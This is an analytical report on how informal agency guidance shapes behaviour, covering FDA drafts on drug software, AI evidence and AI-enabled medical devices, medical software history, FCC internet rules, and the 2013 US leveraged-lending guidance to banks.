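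### Evidence that drafts change what companies do

Most of the evidence that companies act on drafts is testimony. Seiguer and Smith interviewed eight FDA officials and twelve representatives of drug, biotechnology and food companies. Most of the industry group said companies treat guidance no differently from rules. They wanted consistency above all, and for competitors to face the same demands. One said most business people do not know the difference between guidance and rules. Some thought a draft was practically final once it appeared, because the FDA rarely changed its position after comments, and several were concerned that old drafts had come to serve as final guidance.

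These interviews match what Parrillo heard more than a decade later, but both studies are weaker for relying mostly on insiders. Seiguer and Smith chose their interviewees with help from FDA officials, and many of those from industry had once worked at the agency. Neither study compared what companies did before and after a particular draft.

Generic drugs suit such a comparison. To sell one, a company usually has to show that the generic is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the body absorbs the same amount of the active ingredient at about the same rate. The FDA publishes product-specific guidances that recommend how to test this for individual drugs. In a February Federal Register notice, the agency announced another batch, all drafts or revised drafts (FDA, 2026).

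The FDA has also promised to publish many of these documents early. *Information Extraction From FDA Drug Labeling to Enhance Product-Specific Guidance Assessment* reports that, for 90 percent of new, non-complex drugs approved on or after 1 October 2017, the agency committed to issuing guidance at least two years before the earliest date a generic company could lawfully apply. The timing suggests that the FDA expects companies to design their studies around these documents, but the commitment does not show that companies changed anything in response.

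Researchers could find out by comparing drugs approved shortly before the October 2017 cut-off with drugs approved shortly after it, to see whether generic companies applied sooner, or had fewer studies rejected, when the promise applied. A simple comparison of drugs with and without guidance would be less reliable, because the FDA might write guidance first for the drugs that generic companies most want to copy, and those drugs would attract more applications anyway.

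For new drugs, the obvious test is whether trials begun after a disease-specific draft use the outcomes it recommends more often than earlier trials did. An increase could have other causes, because the FDA may write a draft only after specialists have started to agree, and companies may have heard the same advice in meetings. Comparison with trials for similar diseases that have no draft would help separate the draft's effect from these other causes. Removing a draft can also provide evidence of its influence. In 2025 the FDA took down its draft on plans for enrolling a more diverse range of patients in trials. If companies kept making such plans, the draft was probably not their main reason.

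### The guidance on software for prescription drugs

The FDA's guidance on software for prescription drugs shows what companies may do during a long wait. It covers apps that a drug company supplies with its medicine, which the FDA calls "prescription drug use-related software". Such an app might remind patients to take the medicine or help them manage side effects. Drug companies wanted to know when they could describe an app on the drug's official label, which would let them tell doctors that the FDA had reviewed evidence of the app's benefit.

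The FDA first published a proposed framework in 2018. Under it, a company could describe an app on a drug's label if it had substantial evidence that using the app with the drug improved an outcome that mattered to patients. The FDA gave the example of a reminder app for a diabetes drug. If a trial showed that patients with the app had better blood sugar control than patients taking the drug alone, the company could describe the app on the label.

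The FDA took the next step only when it had a deadline. In an agreement with the drug industry over the fees companies pay for reviews, it had promised to publish a draft, revised or final document by the end of the 2023 fiscal year, according to AgencyIQ's *Following a 2018 draft framework, FDA unveils long-awaited PDURS draft guidance*. The FDA announced *Regulatory Considerations for Prescription Drug Use-Related Software* (2023) on 19 September 2023, eleven days before the fiscal year ended. A draft was enough to keep the promise, so the agreement put no pressure on the FDA to finalize the guidance.

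The draft was less welcoming than the framework to standalone apps, which do not take data from a device such as an inhaler. The FDA now described these apps as more like optional tools and said they should generally stay off the label unless there was an additional reason to include them, such as being necessary for using the drug safely and effectively. Companies could still submit trial evidence of a benefit, but the FDA's example was now an app connected to a device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance Outlining Its Regulatory Approach to Prescription Drug Use* (2023) noted that the FDA would now also treat what the app displayed as part of the required label in some cases, so a company might need the agency's approval before updating its software.

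Some companies went ahead without waiting for final guidance. In October 2024 Click Therapeutics, which develops software as medical treatment, launched a line of products that combine software with drugs, citing growing interest in the draft. A dated, public launch is better evidence than an opinion about what companies usually do. But Click was advertising to drug companies and already had the necessary technology. It was offering to begin developing combined products, which is a much smaller commitment than paying for a new trial.

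A year later the American Telemedicine Association, a trade group, sent the FDA a detailed critique. ATA Action's *Comments on Draft Guidance for Industry* (2025) reported that several drug manufacturers had already begun developing clinically tested software for drug labels, most of it standalone, and said the draft's ambiguity would slow adoption and discourage investment. The association asked the FDA to return to the 2018 wording, define its terms, and state plainly that standalone apps could qualify.

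Both claims can be true, since some companies may have gone ahead while others stayed away. The first is easier to check, because a company that builds an app eventually has a product to show. Companies that stayed away leave little evidence, so nobody can easily say how much investment the draft prevented. The association's members also wanted a more permissive text, which gave them a reason to emphasise the harm caused by the uncertainty.

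These companies were mostly building the kind of product that the draft treated less favourably. They seem to have relied more on the 2018 framework, or on their chances of changing the FDA's mind, than on the draft's wording. The association wrote that companies had shown the agency several examples of standalone apps since the draft appeared, which suggests that firms do not simply obey a draft. For these companies, the draft may have mattered more as a sign that the FDA was serious about the subject.

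The FDA published the final guidance on 20 October 2026, a date confirmed by its list of new drug guidance. The final version came about three years and one month (1,127 days) after the draft and some eight years after the framework. According to the announcement in FDA (2026), a standalone app should appear on the label if the company can show either that it is essential for safe and effective use or that it brings a meaningful clinical benefit. The association had asked for the second route to be clear. The agency will treat most of what companion apps display as promotional material and will generally expect apps connected to devices to appear on the label.

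A company that started testing a standalone app in 2024 therefore guessed right, while one that dropped such an app because of the draft would have given up a product that the final guidance allows. The FDA said its decision "ends longstanding uncertainty", which supports the association's complaint that the draft had left companies unsure. The change also counts against the view, common among Seiguer and Smith's interviewees, that drafts are effectively final.

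### The draft on AI evidence in drug applications

Drug companies are now in a similar position with AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), issued as a draft on 7 January, covers AI models that produce evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. A company might, for example, use a model to predict which trial patients are likely to have a dangerous reaction.

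Such models can be wrong in ways that reviewers would struggle to notice. The data may represent some patients badly, the model's reasoning may be opaque, its outputs may be hard to verify, and its performance may change over time, as Sterne Kessler's *FDA Issues Draft Guidances for AI Use in Medical Devices* explains. The FDA proposes a seven-step process to address these problems. A company starts by defining the model's role and scope, and then assesses the risk of relying on it. The evidence needed to show that the model is credible depends on that risk. A model that decides which patients can go home without monitoring would presumably need much stronger evidence than one that picks out records for a doctor to check. Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the FDA proposes to use the process itself as well.

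The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and the FDA's list of final documents up to 20 October does not include it. By then it was 651 days old. The drug centre took an average of 710 days to finalise a draft in the early 2010s, so the guidance is not late by the agency's own standards. If it takes as long as the software guidance did, it will become final in February 2028.

Some readers already treat the draft guidance as settled. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, a trade press article published while the guidance was still a draft, described a framework that companies "will be expected to apply". This is only one writer's reading, and it does not show that companies have changed their models or that reviewers have rejected evidence for departing from the draft. But a company preparing an application now has to document its model somehow, and following the draft's seven steps may take little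 extra work.

The FDA may also find this text easier to keep current than many others, because its method for assessing a model does not depend on one kind of technology. A company can apply the same steps to a model that did not exist in January 2025. But two companies, or two reviewers, may disagree on how much evidence a given risk requires. A final version could settle some of these disagreements with worked examples. Until it appears, companies will have to ask the FDA case by case, and their competitors may not learn the answers.

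## Did informal policy help the US regulator keep up with medical software?

For most of the past forty years, the FDA has regulated medical software mainly through guidance. Software changes much faster than drugs, which the FDA also regulates, so this record is a useful test of whether informal policy helps an agency keep up. It is also the main evidence in a dispute among three legal writers.

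### The dispute over agency threats

*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends agencies that threaten firms instead of making a rule when an industry is changing quickly. Most legal scholars disapprove of the practice. Wu uses "threat" to mean a warning, without legal force, that the agency may act against something firms are doing or planning to do. An official might give the warning in a speech, a letter or a private meeting.

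Wu argues that when a technology is new, officials don't know enough to write a good binding rule, and a bad one may last for years. But if they do nothing, firms will settle on their business models without anyone speaking for the public. A threat lets the agency influence the industry during this period and easily change its mind later. Wu accepts that the argument is much weaker for a settled industry, and that it relies on officials to represent the public's interest.

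Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, rejects almost every step of Wu's argument for agency threats. Brito argues that an agency that lacks facts can hold workshops, open an inquiry, or begin a rulemaking and abandon it. Officials who know too little to write a good rule also know too little to make a good threat, and a mistaken threat does harm if firms obey it. To protect their reputation, officials may refuse to withdraw it. Brito's more basic objection is that firms need to know in advance how the government will use its power. Wu lists improper uses of threats, such as evading limits set by Congress, but Brito objects that nobody would enforce the list.

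Brito's main example is a company that began selling small, powerful magnets as a desk toy in 2009. Some children swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines. The company changed its warnings and cooperated with a recall, but Brito argues that threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission eventually drove it out of business. The case, which Brito calls an anecdote, shows that informal pressure can ruin a firm, but it is weaker evidence that the pressure was a mistake, because children were getting hurt.

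Brito is right that an agency can gather facts without threatening anyone, but an inquiry may do little to restrain firms while it runs. Whether threats are as risky as rules also depends on how long each lasts. A mistaken threat might cost firms as much per month as a mistaken rule and still do less damage if the agency drops it sooner. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether agencies revise their informal policies as they learn.

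*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) argues that agencies that begin with a cautious, informal policy often have little reason to revisit it until a disaster forces them to. Meanwhile, the policy becomes a weak default, even as the technology spreads and people depend on it more. Cortez would accept agency threats for a short time, as a step towards binding rules. He worries that agencies will settle for too little, unlike Brito, who worries that threats give them too much power.

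### The draft that lasted seventeen years

Cortez's test case began with a radiation machine, the Therac-25. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave some patients in the United States and Canada up to 100 times the intended dose, and several died. Its Canadian manufacturer had replaced the physical safety devices in earlier models with software. *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (Cortez, 2014) recounts that typing too fast could cause an error, and that the screen showed messages such as "MALFUNCTION 54" that the manual did not explain. Operators saw so many errors that they stopped taking them seriously.

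In 1986 the head of the FDA promised to regulate software as little as public health and safety allowed. The agency published a draft policy in 1987, and revised it in 1989, on which software it would regulate as a medical device. The draft exempted programs that advised medical staff, as long as the programs left enough time for "competent human intervention". Cortez gives the example of a program that recommends a dose well in advance, so that a nurse can question it. The FDA would worry more about one that told the nurse to inject the dose immediately.

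Some people doubted from the start that software belonged with other medical devices. In 1986, Professor Vincent Brannigan told Congress that FDA staff seemed to regard software as "some kind of new bedpan" (quoted in Kim, 2026, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*).

The FDA never finalised the draft. It held a workshop on software in 1996, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2011), and withdrew the document in January 2005, more than seventeen years after the first version. The agency explained in *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011) that medical software had grown and diversified so much that a single policy was impractical. This is a good reason for withdrawing the draft, but it doesn't explain why the FDA left an outdated text in place for so long. The agency issued no general policy to replace the draft, so lawyers kept using it to advise clients after its withdrawal.

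This is strong evidence for Cortez's claim that informal policies can harden. It is less clear that the draft was a threat in Wu's sense. According to Brito, Wu excludes documents that merely set out policy, and much of the FDA's draft was a promise to leave firms alone. Such a promise may be especially likely to become outdated, because the firms that benefit from it have no reason to ask the agency to update it.

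Cortez also argues that the FDA's approach failed to protect patients. Between 2009 and 2011 the New York Times documented several hundred serious injuries from a newer generation of radiation machines. In New York State, it found 621 mistakes between 2001 and 2008. One breast cancer patient in Brooklyn received three and a half times the intended dose in 27 sessions because a metal wedge that should have shaped the beam was missing. The screen displayed "wedge OUT" each time, but the staff didn't notice.

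The striking resemblance to the Therac-25 does not show that the draft policy caused the injuries. The FDA regulated radiation machines as devices throughout, and the draft's exemption covered software that gave advice. From 1996 a binding regulation also required device makers to control how they designed their products, including software. Many of the 621 mistakes, such as the 50 cases in which patients received radiation meant for someone else, may have had little to do with software. There is also no estimate of how many mistakes stricter rules would have prevented.

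Hospital record systems and other health information technology are more relevant evidence, because the FDA mostly left them alone. In February 2010 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, acknowledged that the agency had "largely refrained from enforcing" its requirements for them, Morgan Lewis reported. By then the FDA had received voluntary reports of 260 malfunctions, 44 injuries and six deaths connected with these systems. Voluntary reports miss many cases, and these do not prove that the systems caused the harm, but they show that the FDA knew of possible harm in an area where it had chosen to do little.

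### The internet rules that did not last

Cortez contrasts the FDA with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet networks. In 2004 its chairman, Michael Powell, gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including their customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. The company agreed in less than a month to follow Powell's principles and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

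The FCC put similar principles into a policy statement in 2005 and enforced it against Comcast, a large internet provider, in 2008. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the order against Comcast because the FCC lacked the necessary authority. The FCC could no longer rely on the policy statement, and later that year it adopted binding rules through notice and comment. Cortez recommends this sequence, in which an agency starts with threats and soon replaces them with law, but the FCC followed it partly because of the court's decision.

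The binding rules were fragile. In January 2014 the same court struck down the bans on blocking and on unreasonable discrimination between kinds of traffic, leaving only a duty for providers to disclose how they managed their networks. The FCC adopted stronger rules on a different legal basis in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and voted to restore them in 2024. Another appeals court suspended the restored rules before they took effect, and in January 2025 it held that the FCC had no power to make them.

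Internet providers therefore had less certainty under binding rules than Cortez's comparison suggests. This partly supports Wu, who expected rules for a new industry to cause long periods of uncertainty in the courts. It also supports Brito's complaint that Powell had demanded things the FCC could not lawfully require. But a binding FDA rule on software would probably have been safer in court, because the FDA has much clearer authority over medical devices. The FCC's experience is therefore a poor guide to how an FDA rule would have fared.

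Two cases are too few to show that binding rules work better. The FCC and the FDA had different legal authority, and the FCC was applying a few principles to network companies while the FDA faced thousands of products with very different risks. The cases do show that an informal policy can go unrevised for many years, so an agency's ability to update such a policy does not guarantee that it will.

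A better test would compare many types of device. Rogers (2023) did this for a related question, comparing device types after the FDA relaxed their requirements with types whose requirements stayed the same. The types with relaxed requirements had more and better new technology, more new firms and lower prices for the procedures that used them. Deaths and serious injuries from defective devices did not rise significantly. Rogers studied lighter requirements, not the use of guidance in place of rules, but the result is a reason not to assume that weaker oversight always harms patients.

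### Apps and advice for doctors

The FDA did use a binding rule to deregulate one kind of software. Under US law, a new type of device automatically falls into the highest-risk class, which needs full approval before sale, unless the agency moves it. In February 2011 the FDA moved software that only stores, transfers, converts or displays data from medical devices into the lowest-risk class. In June 2014 it announced in draft guidance that it would not enforce even the remaining requirements, as The Gray Sheet's *FDA Medical Device Data Systems Rule Still Raising Questions* noted. This is a problem for Cortez's remedy, because a binding rule cannot prevent a weak default if the agency stops enforcing it.

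For mobile apps, the FDA returned to guidance, publishing a draft in July 2011 and a final version in September 2013. It would regulate apps that controlled a medical device or turned a phone into one, and ignore apps that were not devices, such as electronic textbooks. For apps that met the legal definition of a device but posed little risk, the FDA said it would exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning that it did not intend to enforce the law against them. It still "strongly recommends" that the makers of these apps follow its quality rules, which Cortez criticises as telling firms to obey rules that might not apply to them.

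FDA leaders defended the policy in a 2018 article, apparently reprinted in Braceworks' *Viewpoint* (2018), as a way to give the market clarity and deregulate low-risk functions. That defence is reasonable for a calorie counter, but Cortez was concerned about apps that combine medical knowledge with a patient's own data to suggest a diagnosis. The FDA largely left this difficult category for later guidance. The agency had abandoned its 1989 draft, but it revised the apps policy in FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) and again in 2022.

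The later guidance on diagnosis and treatment took much longer. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempted some clinical decision support software, meaning programs that help a doctor choose a diagnosis or treatment. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the law's four criteria for exemption. For example, the program must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. This second requirement resembles the FDA's old idea of competent human intervention and has the same weakness, because people tend to trust computers even when they suspect an error.

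The FDA had to explain how it would apply these criteria. Its first draft mattered because it was unclear what the agency would regulate, according to *To Be (a Device) Or Not to Be?* (Leaf, 2017). Companies objected strongly, and in September 2019 the agency published a second draft based more on risk. Industry welcomed it, according to Citeline's *Industry Optimistic About Second CDS Draft Guidance*. This is how drafts are supposed to work, but the final version of September 2022 did not end the argument.

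Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA when it published the first draft, criticized the final guidance. He argued that it "added new uncertainties" and could keep useful AI tools out of electronic medical records, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that others, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had imposed conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute.

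The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against a program that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define this phrase. The agency also did not ask for comments, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered unusual for changes of this size. On 7 January, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

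The FDA can therefore change informal policy quickly when its leaders want to. But a company that relies on enforcement discretion has only the agency's word, and a later commissioner could reverse the policy just as quickly. Brito feared this kind of uncertainty, although in this case the firms benefit from it for now.

The table compares how long the FDA took to respond to four developments. The starting dates are debatable, since few people used health apps when the iPhone first appeared.

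| Development | First FDA document | Final guidance | Time to final guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 overdoses, from 1985 | Draft, September 1987 | None | Never; withdrawn in January 2005 |
| First iPhone, June 2007 | Draft on mobile apps, July 2011 | September 2013 | About six years |
| Cures Act exemption, December 2016 | Draft on decision support, December 2017 | September 2022 | Almost six years |
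| AI devices authorised in every quarter, from 2016 | Discussion paper on changes to AI devices, April 2019 | December 2024 | More than eight years |

Final guidance can also go out of date. The FDA took 16 years to propose an overhaul of its 2005 guidance on what companies should submit when seeking permission to sell a device containing software. The Epstein Becker Green lawyer who analysed the FDA's delays with drug guidance said that by then reviewers "really haven't been following" the old version.

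### Approving an AI device's future changes

By 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. Kim found that authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024, and that 96 percent of the devices reached the market through 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Therac-25 entered the US market the same way. Kim considers comparing a new device with an existing one meaningless for AI systems, and would regulate them as drugs or through a new FDA centre. This criticism is a little too sweeping, because the FDA can ask for test results in a 510(k) application, but a device can still reach the market without a clinical trial.

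AI devices are also hard to regulate because their makers want to keep changing them. A company may retrain a model on new data several times a year, but it normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA first tried to solve this problem for software in general by assessing companies instead of products. Under its precertification pilot, a company with a good record of designing and testing software could release some products with little or no review (Cortez, *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*). The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 after concluding that it would need a new statute to implement the idea.

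A predetermined change control plan is a narrower solution. The maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without applying again. The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the standards that the new version must meet.
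- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans and wants it to work with a new brand of scanner. Its plan might commit the company to testing the retrained model on 1,000 scans from that brand and releasing the update only if the model finds at least 95 percent of the bleeds (these figures are invented). If the model meets this and the plan's other standards, the company can release the update without a new application. A version that also looked for tumours would need a new application because it would have a new purpose.

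The FDA proposed the basic idea of these plans in its 2019 discussion paper. In February 2020 it authorised software with such a plan, an AI program that guides medical staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section also limits gradual drift, because another company that wants to show its device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The FDA published draft guidance on the plans in 2023 and a final version in December 2024.

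This is close to the sequence Cortez recommends, since the FDA tried the idea informally and Congress made it law less than four years later. It also preserves some of the flexibility Wu wants. The statute doesn't specify how often a company may retrain a model or how accurate the model must be. The company proposes those details for its device, and once the FDA has authorised them, the company must follow them or apply again.

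In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices more generally. It recommends that makers include details in their applications such as how they chose their data, how they tested the model on different groups of patients, and how they will monitor its performance after sale. The draft recommends much more detail than the 1989 policy did, and it treats a device as something that will keep changing. But it only makes recommendations, whereas an authorised change control plan sets conditions for a particular device.

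Kim's main concern is that the FDA's recent approach relies more on monitoring devices after sale, which the agency has not done especially well. Change control plans only partly meet this concern. The FDA approves the tests in advance, but the company runs them and decides whether the new version has passed. The agency may not see the results unless it inspects the company or something goes wrong.

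It is also hard to tell how much companies use the plans. Researchers can look for them in the summaries the FDA publishes when it authorises devices, but this would only show how many companies have permission to make changes. An update made under a plan needs no new authorisation, so it may leave no public record at the FDA.

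## What did guidance to banks change?

The evidence is better for guidance to banks than for guidance to makers of drugs or medical devices, because supervisors and commercial databases record large loans individually. Researchers can therefore check whether lending changed after a particular document appeared. They have done this most thoroughly for the 2013 US guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies with a lot of debt for their size. A typical borrower is a company that a private equity firm is buying mostly with borrowed money.

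Three agencies issued the guidance together in March 2013, a year after publishing a proposed version. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises other state-chartered banks.

Leveraged lending was growing fast at the time, more of the investors were outside bank regulation, and lenders were accepting weaker terms. These trends resembled the mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), a Liberty Street Economics post by three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Elliot Ganz of the LSTA, the loan market's trade association, told SFNet that regulators were also concerned about loans that banks made in order to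 sell. Banks often arrange a leveraged loan and sell most of it to investors, so limiting how much they keep might have little effect on the loans they arrange.

### What the agencies asked for

The agencies set minimum expectations for nearly every stage of a leveraged loan, from the bank's first assessment of the borrower to its response if the borrower got into trouble. Most of these expectations were general. For example, a bank was supposed to decide how much leveraged lending it was willing to do and to check that each borrower could reduce its debt to a sustainable level within a reasonable time.

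The guidance also included two numerical tests, described in a note to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The agencies said that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings would raise concerns in most industries. They measured earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of the cash a business produces. They also treated a company as able to repay if it could pay off at least half of its total debt within five to seven years.

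Suppose a company earns $50 million a year on this measure and wants to raise its total debt to $320 million, or 6.4 times its earnings. After paying its other costs, it has $20 million a year left to repay debt. It could therefore repay $140 million in seven years, about 44 percent of the total, so it would fail both tests. With $280 million of debt and the same spare cash, it would just pass both.

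The agencies let each bank choose its own definition of a leveraged loan and listed common signs, such as total debt above four times the borrower's earnings or the use of the money for a buyout. Some banks went by the borrower's debt and others by its credit rating, the purpose of the loan or the interest rate, so two banks could hold identical loans and report different amounts of leveraged lending. The agencies did not forbid larger loans, but banks had to guess how many loans above six times earnings they could make before an examiner objected.

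The European Central Bank's 2017 guidance was more precise. It counts a loan as leveraged if the borrower's total debt exceeds four times its earnings or if a private equity firm or similar investor owns the borrower, with exceptions such as loans to small firms, according to White & Case's *Greater flexibility for leveraged lending?*. The clear definition evidently did not settle everything, because the central bank still wrote to bank chief executives about its expectations in 2022.

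### How examiners gave it force

The US agencies told GAO that before taking formal action against a bank, they would have to find separately that it had done something unsafe or unsound. Most of the pressure came earlier, during ordinary supervision. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) describes how examiners enforced the guidance through supervisory letters and meetings. Banks keep these letters confidential, so outsiders cannot count them or compare what examiners demanded of different banks.

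On 7 November 2014 the agencies published answers to frequently asked questions about the guidance. They stated that it applied to loans a bank arranged for other lenders to hold, loans it bought from others, and lending by nonbank companies in a banking group. Calem, Correa and Lee (2017), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, thought the detail of these answers suggested that examiners had been actively following up since 2013 and might have found weaknesses in banks' risk management.

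### When banks responded

The main study of the results is *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (2018), by the same three New York Fed economists, Kim, Plosser and Santos. They used data on syndicated loans, which several lenders make together under one agreement, to compare banks with nonbanks. Nonbanks are lenders, such as investment funds, that do not take deposits and are outside bank supervision. They also separated out the few banks whose failure could threaten the financial system, which supervisors watch most closely.

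Banks' leveraged lending rose for about a year and a half after the agencies issued the final guidance. It fell only after the November 2014 answers, and only at the most closely supervised banks. Those banks' share of the market dropped by 11.0 percentage points by number of loans and 5.4 points by value. If the market had otherwise stayed the same, the loans they gave up would have been about half the average size, so these banks seem to have kept more of the large deals. This inference is rough because the market was also changing.

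In their 2016 post, the economists had interpreted the timing differently. They counted loans with an interest rate at least 2.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then the usual benchmark, and found that total leveraged lending by banks and nonbanks peaked in early 2013. They suggested that the guidance might have slowed this lending. However, a general fall in rates could move loans below the cut-off without lenders becoming more cautious. The economists replied that such a fall should also have reduced the count for nonbanks, but nonbanks' lending rose. Their later study is more informative because it separates the effects of the original guidance from those of the 2014 answers.

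Calem and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, used bank supervisors' registry of large syndicated loans to calculate what share of each lender's new term loans from late 2009 to the third quarter of 2015 went to companies with low credit ratings. They allowed for interest rates, market volatility and investors' appetite for risky bonds, in case demand for risky loans had changed for other reasons.

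| | Kim and colleagues | Calem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Lenders' share of the leveraged loan market | Risky loans as a share of each lender's own new syndicated term loans |
| After the March 2013 guidance | Bank lending kept rising | No lasting change at banks |
| After the November 2014 answers | The most closely supervised banks lost 11.0 points of market share by number and 5.4 by value | Over the next year, banks' share was about 27 points below its average since the crisis |
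| Which banks responded | Only the most closely supervised | Both those in the Federal Reserve's stress tests and those outside them |
| Nonbanks | Gained business | No clear change after the answers |

The two studies agree on the timing, which is reassuring because they used different data and measures. They disagree about which banks responded, possibly because a bank can change its own mix of loans without losing any share of the leveraged loan market. Suppose a small bank makes 14 syndicated loans, 10 of them risky, and a year later makes 20, again with 10 risky ones. The risky share of its lending has fallen from 71 to 50 percent. The Calem study would record that fall, but a study of market shares might not.

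The size of the effect is less certain than its timing. Calem and colleagues' estimates of the fall range from 15 to 37 percentage points, depending on which lenders they included and how long they assumed the effect lasted. In their full sample, foreign banks cut back much more than US banks, and some of the estimates for US banks were too uncertain to rule out no change. This weakens the case that the guidance caused the fall, because the researchers describe foreign banks as not directly subject to it. They suggest that the European debt crisis may have made foreign banks more cautious. The difference between foreign and US banks mostly disappeared among the 125 most active lenders, perhaps because the large foreign banks in that group have US operations that the same agencies supervise.

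The researchers also found no effect on loans to the weakest companies, those rated CCC or below. Almost all of the fall was in loans to companies rated one or two grades higher. Banks may already have been making few of the worst loans, but these figures show no sign that the agencies stopped the most dangerous lending in particular, if that was their aim.

There is even less sign that banks reacted to the March 2012 proposal. According to the New York Fed post, leveraged lending grew rapidly in 2011 and 2012 and did not peak until around the time the final guidance appeared. Neither study tested the proposal separately, so lending might have grown faster without it. Some lenders may also have hurried to make loans before the final version. Calem and colleagues did find that the risky share of bank lending rose briefly in the first quarter after the guidance, although they thought this might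 be a coincidence.

In this case, publishing a draft or even adopting a final version was not enough. Unlike a drug company awaiting approval, a bank can make a leveraged loan first and hear the examiner's objection later. The loans were also profitable, and one of Parrillo's interviewees said that a bank might quarrel with its regulator over a large enough business.

It is harder to say why the November 2014 answers made the difference. Calem and colleagues concluded that guidance restrains lending only if supervisors are clear enough about its aim. The New York Fed economists suggested that the answers gave the guidance "more teeth" by specifying more of the loans it covered. But Ganz recalled that the regulators' interest in loans made for sale was "very clear", and Calem and colleagues thought the 2013 text already dealt with them. A third explanation is therefore more plausible. Examiners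 had been pressing banks privately for months, and the answers confirmed that the examiners would not give way. If so, a regulator without examiners to follow up could publish equally clear answers and see little change.

Legal power does not guarantee a lasting effect either. Calem and colleagues also studied the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests. In these tests, the Fed estimates how large banks would cope with a severe recession, and it can stop a weak bank from raising its dividend. After the first annual test, in 2011, the banks' share of new large mortgages fell by about 3.4 percentage points in the average state over three quarters. The later tests had no consistent effect, probably because the banks had built up more capital by then.

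### A comparison with property loans

Guidance on commercial property loans seems to have worked better. In 2006 the agencies warned banks about holding too many loans on offices, shops and building projects. A bank could expect closer scrutiny if its construction loans reached the level of its total capital, the funds it has to absorb losses. It could also expect scrutiny if all its commercial property loans reached three times its capital and had grown by at least half in three years. Bassett and Marsh, in a study cited by Calem and colleagues, found that the guidance significantly affected the growth of property lending at the banks it concerned most.

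Both sets of guidance included numerical tests, but the property thresholds were easier to apply. They covered a bank's entire portfolio, so the bank and its examiner could work out from its accounts whether it exceeded them. The leveraged lending tests applied to individual loans, depended on forecasts of a borrower's earnings, and covered only loans that the bank itself classified as leveraged.

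This is some evidence that measurable thresholds help, but one comparison cannot prove it. Property prices began to fall soon after the 2006 guidance, so the banks with the most property loans had the most reason to cut back anyway. The borrowers also had different alternatives, because a small local builder may have found it harder than a private equity-owned company to replace a bank loan.

### Where the loans went

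When the most closely supervised banks made fewer leveraged loans, nonbanks made more. This is an example of leakage, in which an activity moves from firms that a requirement covers to firms outside it. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, so the loans that moved did not necessarily become riskier. But they found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund these loans. Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks indirectly, which is why the economists wrote of a "revolving door".

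Such an arrangement protects a bank because the fund's investors take losses first. Suppose that instead of lending a company $100 million directly, a bank lends $60 million to a fund, which adds $40 million from its own investors and lends the company the full $100 million. If the company can repay only $70 million, the fund's investors bear the whole $30 million loss, which the bank would have borne on a direct loan. If the company repays $50 million, the investors lose their $40 million and the bank loses $10 million, compared with $50 million on a direct loan.

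The bank is safer in both cases, so the guidance was still useful despite leakage. But the bank's risk falls by less than its direct lending does, and that risk becomes harder for supervisors to see. They can examine the bank's loan to the fund, but they may know little about the companies the fund lends to or what other banks have lent it.

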